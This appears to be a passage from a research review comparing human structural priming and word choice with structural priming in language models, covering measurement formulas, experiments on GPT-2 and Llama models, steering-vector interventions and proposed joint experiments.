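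| Koranda and colleagues | Practising a word four times as often, and usually more recently | Yes, when the rare word was closer |
| Lee and colleagues | Using common words, or showing a word shortly before | Sometimes |

The clearest conflict between ease and meaning comes from the compass experiments, which varied how often people practised individual words and did not involve sentence structure. The strongest evidence on repeated structures comes from experiments where ease and meaning did not conflict. A recently repeated structure could also make people express their meaning less accurately, but neither group of experiments establishes this.

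### Saving effort or helping the listener

MacDonald (2013), in *How language production shapes language form and comprehension*, argues that speakers favour certain forms because planning a sentence is hard. Speakers can make it easier by starting with the words that come to mind soonest, which gives them time to find the others. MacDonald calls this Easy First. They can also reuse the structure of a recent sentence, which MacDonald calls Plan Reuse. MacDonald treats a structure as a plan retrieved from long-term memory, and each use makes it easier to retrieve. On this view, structural priming is one case of a general tendency to reuse plans. People also tend to recall lists in a familiar order, and there is some evidence that watching or performing actions can affect the structure of a later sentence.

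Easy First and Plan Reuse can favour different sentences. Suppose a speaker has just used a passive and now wants to say that a noise startled a boy. Plan Reuse favours "The boy was startled by the noise", but if "noise" comes to mind before "boy", Easy First favours "The noise startled the boy".

Reuse also needs limits, because a word that stays too active after a speaker says it can intrude on the next one. MacDonald cites evidence that when fluent adults make mistakes, they more often say a word or sound too early than repeat an old one. Young children make more errors overall, and a larger share of their errors are repetitions. Learning to speak fluently therefore seems to include learning to move on from what one has just said.

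Replying to MacDonald in *Production preferences cannot be understood without reference to communication*, Jaeger (2013) accepts that ease matters but argues that speakers also choose forms that help listeners understand them. For example, speakers who aren't ready with the next word often add an "uh" or an optional "that", as in "I think that you're right". If they only wanted to save effort, they could pause until the word was ready. The extra words may instead give the listener information. "That" indicates what kind of phrase is coming, and even "uh" suggests that the next word will be unexpected. When speakers use both, they tend to say "that uh", with the more informative word first, although "uh" is easier to say.

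Speakers are also more likely to leave out words that the listener can guess. Japanese has an optional marker for the object of a sentence. Speakers tend to omit it when the meaning is likely, as when a doctor treats a grandmother, and to keep it when the grandmother treats the doctor. Ease of production alone doesn't explain this difference.

Speakers may learn from experience which forms succeed, for example when a listener looks confused or asks a question. Jaeger doesn't claim that they work out what each listener knows before every sentence. The compass experiments provide only limited evidence on whether speakers learn from such feedback. Participants who saw their score after every answer had a boundary shift of 7.2°, compared with 6.0° for those who saw it after every eighth answer. More frequent feedback didn't make people noticeably more accurate, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap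 and the score also rewarded speed. Koranda and colleagues add that common, less precise words can sometimes make communication more efficient overall, so a choice that saves the speaker effort need not be bad for the listener.

A more direct test would vary the reward for accuracy. Suppose a practised word saves the speaker effort worth C points, and each degree of accuracy is worth V points. A speaker who weighs the two should choose the practised word as long as it is less than C / V degrees worse than the rare one. If C is 6 and V is 1, the boundary shifts by 6°. Doubling the reward for accuracy should halve the shift to 3°, and a tighter deadline should increase it if time pressure makes rare words harder to retrieve.

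*When precision pays* sets out two experiments of this kind, again using invented words for compass directions. One varies the deadline and how much more often people practise some words than others. The other varies the reward for precise answers. If the shift shrank as the reward grew, that would mean people weigh effort against accuracy when choosing a word. If it stayed at 6° whatever the reward, the preference for practised words would look more like a habit.

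## Structural priming in language models and how far the human comparison holds

Language models also tend to reuse the structure of a recent sentence, even when the new sentence shares no words with it. This matters to the question of copying because a head that copies exact tokens has nothing to copy in that case.

### Measuring priming in a model

Most experiments compare the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made sentences. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, put a prime before a target sentence and calculate

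PE(X) = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

T_X is a target sentence with structure X, P_X is a prime with the same structure, and P_Y is that prime reworded in the alternative structure. For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", P_X might be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and P_Y "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". A priming effect (PE) of 1 means that the target is about 2.7 times as likely after P_X as after P_Y. Earlier researchers trained models briefly on the prime, but here the prime is only text in the context.

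In the gift sentences, prime and target shared no words, not even "a" or "to". Only GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL showed positive effects for all four structures (double-object, prepositional, active and passive). In GPT-2 large, the matching prime made the target more likely in 72% of double-object cases and 65% of prepositional ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023) also found priming between languages.

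Sinclair and colleagues varied the number of matching primes from one to five and found that the priming effect grew with the number, as it does in people. But they compared every run of matching primes with a single mismatching one, so part of the growth may come from the extra text in the same simple style. A fairer baseline would use equal numbers of matching and mismatching primes.

Comparing these scores with human results takes some care. A speaker chooses between two structures, and the human odds ratio compares that choice after each kind of prime. With PO for prepositional and DO for double-object, the same ratio for a model is

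OR = [P(T_PO | P_PO) / P(T_DO | P_PO)] / [P(T_PO | P_DO) / P(T_DO | P_DO)] = exp( PE(PO) + PE(DO) )

So the human figure corresponds to the sum of the two effects. A model with an effect of 0.8 for double-object targets and −0.2 for prepositional ones has an odds ratio of about 1.8. That is close to the average of 1.67 that Mahowald and colleagues found in people when no important words were shared, even though one of the model's effects is negative.

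### Shared words matter more in models

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) tested GPT-2 large and several 7-billion-parameter models in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* Only 26% to 38% of the sentences showed positive priming effects for both structures, and a large effect for one usually went with a small or negative effect for the other. Jumelet and colleagues consider this far more lopsided than human priming.

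Some of the imbalance comes from the measure. The two versions of a target are identical up to the second noun, as in "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball". If a double-object prime makes the shared opening more likely, it raises the measured effect for one structure and lowers it by the same amount for the other, and these changes cancel out in the odds ratio. When Jumelet and colleagues left the opening out, the correlation between the two effects in the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

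They also calculated the effect for each word separately. When the prime and target shared their nouns, only those nouns became more likely, as word copying would predict. When the prime and target shared a verb, later nouns also became more likely, even though they had not appeared before. The repeated verb seems to have affected whether the model predicted a person or a thing next, which requires more than copying a word.

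People show a boost from repeated verbs too, but not from every repeated word. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) found that repeating the subject did not strengthen priming in people, even when the subject came after the verb. Models and people differ most on function words such as "a" and "to". In Jumelet and colleagues' models, shared prepositions were among the strongest predictors of priming, whereas human priming does not depend on repeating them. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) report in *Patterns of Priming in Production* that a direct comparison by Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray and colleagues (2026) found that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words.

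People still show priming after grammatical sentences that make no sense. When Sinclair and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large primes of this kind, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the priming effect became negative for active and prepositional-object targets and shrank for passive and double-object targets. This result comes from one old model that is small by current standards, so newer models may behave more like people.

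### When the model writes the sentence

A model may assign a higher probability to a fixed sentence and still not write one like it. Pucci and colleagues therefore had seven base models complete openings such as "The student sent the" after different primes. All seven produced a structure more often after a matching prime than after the alternative structure, an unrelated kind of sentence or no prime. In this comparison, the prime and the opening shared no words.

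Completions that repeated the structure also repeated more words from the prime. In Phi-2, a score for shared words and phrases rose from 4.3 to 6.7 when the structure matched. Some of this overlap follows from the design, since two prepositional sentences will often both contain "to". Pucci and colleagues used a classifier to label the structures. In hand-checked samples from three models, only 50% to 72% of the completions it labelled prepositional were prepositional, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

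These were base models. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) replaced one speaker's turns in human dialogues with replies from 16 Llama and Gemma models. Every instruction-tuned model shared more grammatical structure with the preceding turn than the human reply had. But the tuned models also overlapped more with unrelated turns than their base versions did. They were also less likely than the base versions to reuse a given grammatical rule, once the analysis accounted for how many rules each reply contained. An assistant's reply can therefore resemble the user's last message in structure because of the assistant's general style, without any priming.

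### Unexpected primes

In people, less expected structures tend to prime more strongly. "Give" usually takes the double-object structure in English, so "The doctor gave a book to the judge" should prime more strongly than "The doctor gave the judge a book". *Aligning Developmental and Processing Accounts of Implicit and Statistical Learning* describes the same effect in children aged three to six. Jumelet and colleagues also found it in language models. Primes to which a model assigned lower probability had larger effects, and so did primes whose verb normally took the other structure.

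Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used this to test how models adapt to their context. For each of 22 verbs, they measured the model's bias towards the prepositional structure (PO) over the double-object structure (DO) by averaging P(PO) / (P(PO) + P(DO)) over sentences with that verb. They then calculated the same share for target sentences after a prime and plotted it against the bias of the prime's verb. If unexpected primes have more effect, the line should slope downwards for both structures. When the prime's verb usually takes the prepositional structure, a double-object prime should lower the share more, and a prepositional prime should raise it less.

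GPT-2 showed no reliable slope for verb bias at any of three sizes. When the recipient was a pronoun, both lines had a slope of −0.078 in GPT-3, and the slopes in Llama-2-13B were −0.059 and −0.099. With ordinary nouns, no model had a slope clearly different from zero. The effect was also modest, since GPT-3's share of prepositional targets changed by about 8 percentage points across the whole range of verb bias, while switching the structure of the prime changed it by 18.

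Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, meaning that the model adjusts more when its prediction was further off. To test this, they trained GPT-2 small on single primes, so that each update depended on the error by design, and the effect appeared. But other processes could also produce the effect. Jumelet and colleagues point out that human text already contains the pattern, so a model could learn to reproduce it without calculating an error for each prime. Bayesian inference also gives more weight to evidence that was unlikely under the starting assumption. Larger models may show a stronger effect, but this is uncertain because GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 also differ in their training data.

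The fitted lines also allow a rough comparison with people. When the prime verb has no bias and the recipients are pronouns, they imply odds ratios of 1.6 to 1.8 in the GPT-2 models and 2.5 to 2.7 in the Llama 2 models and GPT-3. Even priming at the top of that range would barely change a strong preference. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments with fixed phrases, one contrary reply was enough to make some models break the instruction at least half the time. If those models began with a strong tendency to follow the instruction, priming of this size can't explain such an abrupt failure, and the repeated words, or what the reply implies about the task, must contribute much more.

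### Adding a vector in place of the prime

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the effect of priming inside Llama-2-13B. They gave the model several sentences with the same verb and structure, recorded its internal vector at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged the vectors from ten such contexts. They then added this average at the verb of a new sentence that had a different verb and no prime before it.

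For all 22 target verbs, vectors from layer 15 onwards made the prepositional structure more likely when they came from prepositional contexts and less likely when they came from double-object contexts. Vectors from layer 10 did not do this reliably. The researchers tested only six of the 40 layers, so the change could start anywhere from layer 11 to layer 15.

The new sentence had no prime before it, so the model had no earlier words to copy. Structural repetition can therefore come from an internal state, much as a function vector can make a model perform a task. Induction heads may still have helped build that state, because the original contexts repeated the same verb, which gave them an exact match. Attention heads must have carried information from the earlier sentences to the last one.

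Ablation could show whether induction heads are involved, but none of these experiments on gift sentences ablated attention heads. Researchers could ablate the heads with the highest induction scores, except those that also carry function vectors, and measure priming with and without shared words. If copying accounts only for the boost from shared words, that boost should shrink while the rest of the priming remains. If priming without shared words also disappeared, and the model could still process ordinary sentences, those heads must do more than copy tokens.

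Zhou and colleagues next edited the verb bias in each vector. They fitted a regression that predicts the bias from a simplified version of the vector, z, and made the smallest change that produced the bias they wanted:

Δz = (η* − η) β / ‖β‖²

Here β holds the regression coefficients, η is the current prediction and η* is the desired one, both on the regression's scale. With unedited vectors, verbs biased towards the prepositional structure shifted the target further towards that structure. Reversing each verb's bias reversed this relationship, and giving every verb the same bias removed it. Verb bias in the vectors therefore causally affects the size of the shift.

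But without editing, the vectors have the opposite effect from the one error-driven adaptation predicts. A verb's prepositional bias made prepositional targets less likely after ordinary primes, but more likely when the vectors were added. The researchers also defined an error, e = b − s, where b is the verb's prepositional bias and s is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object one. Editing this quantity changed the model's choices from layer 15 onwards. The vectors therefore contain usable information about the error, but adding them doesn't reproduce the stronger effect of unexpected primes.

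Zhou and colleagues compare the vectors to leftover activation in people, and suggest that error-driven adaptation needs a richer change than a single added vector. The reversed relationship may have a simpler explanation. They recorded each vector at a verb, so it probably also represents the verb itself. Adding a vector from "give" may make the model treat another verb partly as "give" and favor the structure "give" usually takes. In line with this, editing verb bias had an effect as early as layer 5, before the vectors reliably produced priming. Vectors from later in the sentence might behave differently.

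### Comparing people and models

The closest human parallel to a conflict between an instruction and a pattern is a speaker who uses an easier but less accurate word. The table compares research on such word choices and on priming with the results for models.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over | Sentence structures, especially with the same verb, and recently used or practised words | Sentence structures, content words, function words, whole replies and tasks |
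| Do the options differ in meaning? | Hardly in priming experiments, slightly in the compass experiments | Hardly in priming experiments, completely for "USA" and "EU" |
| Does more repetition have more effect? | Yes, for structures | Yes, for structures and usually for contrary replies |
| How long does it last? | Across ten unrelated sentences, and up to a week after repeated exposure | Only while the text is in the context; in GPT-2 large, priming of gift sentences dropped sharply after three other sentences |
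| What might reduce it? | More time, though a time limit had mixed effects; the compass experiments did not vary the reward | Written reasoning, which greatly improved instruction-following in the two models tested |

In the compass experiments, an easier word also competes with the participant's own goal of reporting a direction, whereas an instruction to a model is an external request. The model may never adopt it as a goal, or may abandon it because the earlier replies suggest a different task. Hermes-4 70B's French trace looks like a change of goal. The trace in which the model concluded that it should answer "USA" and then output "EU" is closer to a slip of the tongue, because the model had already written down the goal.

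Written reasoning is only loosely comparable to giving a speaker more time, because it adds text that attention heads can use when the model writes its answer, and a speaker gets nothing similar. Human effort has no obvious counterpart in language models. An ordinary language model uses the same amount of computation to produce "USA" as to produce "EU", so repeating itself doesn't save computation.

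The evidence supports applying a few findings about people to language models. Both reuse structures without reusing words, so a repeated pattern alone doesn't show that exact copying caused it. People and at least some models are also sensitive to how expected a prime is. Methods from human studies also work for models, particularly varying repeated words and repeated structures separately.

Equating accessibility with the boost from a copying head, or implicit learning with in-context learning, is only an analogy. Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and the model's weights don't change during a conversation. The human experiments also don't show that people would answer "EU" after 50 contrary replies. The losses of accuracy in those experiments were small, and nobody told the participants to avoid the easier word.

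### One task for both

A version of the compass game could put people and models in the same conflict. Both would practise the eight invented words until they knew them equally well. They would then read a transcript in which earlier players had used one word N times, and name a new arrow that is d degrees closer to another word. The experimenters would truthfully say that they chose the new arrow at random, so that participants wouldn't infer from the transcript where the treasure usually is.

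The results could be fitted with

log odds of the repeated word = c(N) − b·d

where c(N) is the pull of repetition and b is the weight on accuracy. The boundary shift is c(N) / b degrees. If c is 1.2 and b is 0.2, the shift is 6°. Halving c and doubling b both halve it, but they have different effects on arrows exactly halfway between the words. Halving c lowers the choice of the repeated word there from 77% to 65%, while doubling b leaves it at 77%. Experimenters could therefore tell whether a higher reward for people, or written reasoning for models, weakens repetition or strengthens the goal.

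A second condition would replace the goal with an instruction, such as to answer "vorg" whatever the arrow shows, after a transcript full of "pim". Comparing the two conditions would show whether repetition overrides an external instruction more easily than a goal of accuracy, in both people and models. Researchers could also ablate the models' copying heads in both conditions and see whether c falls while b stays the same.
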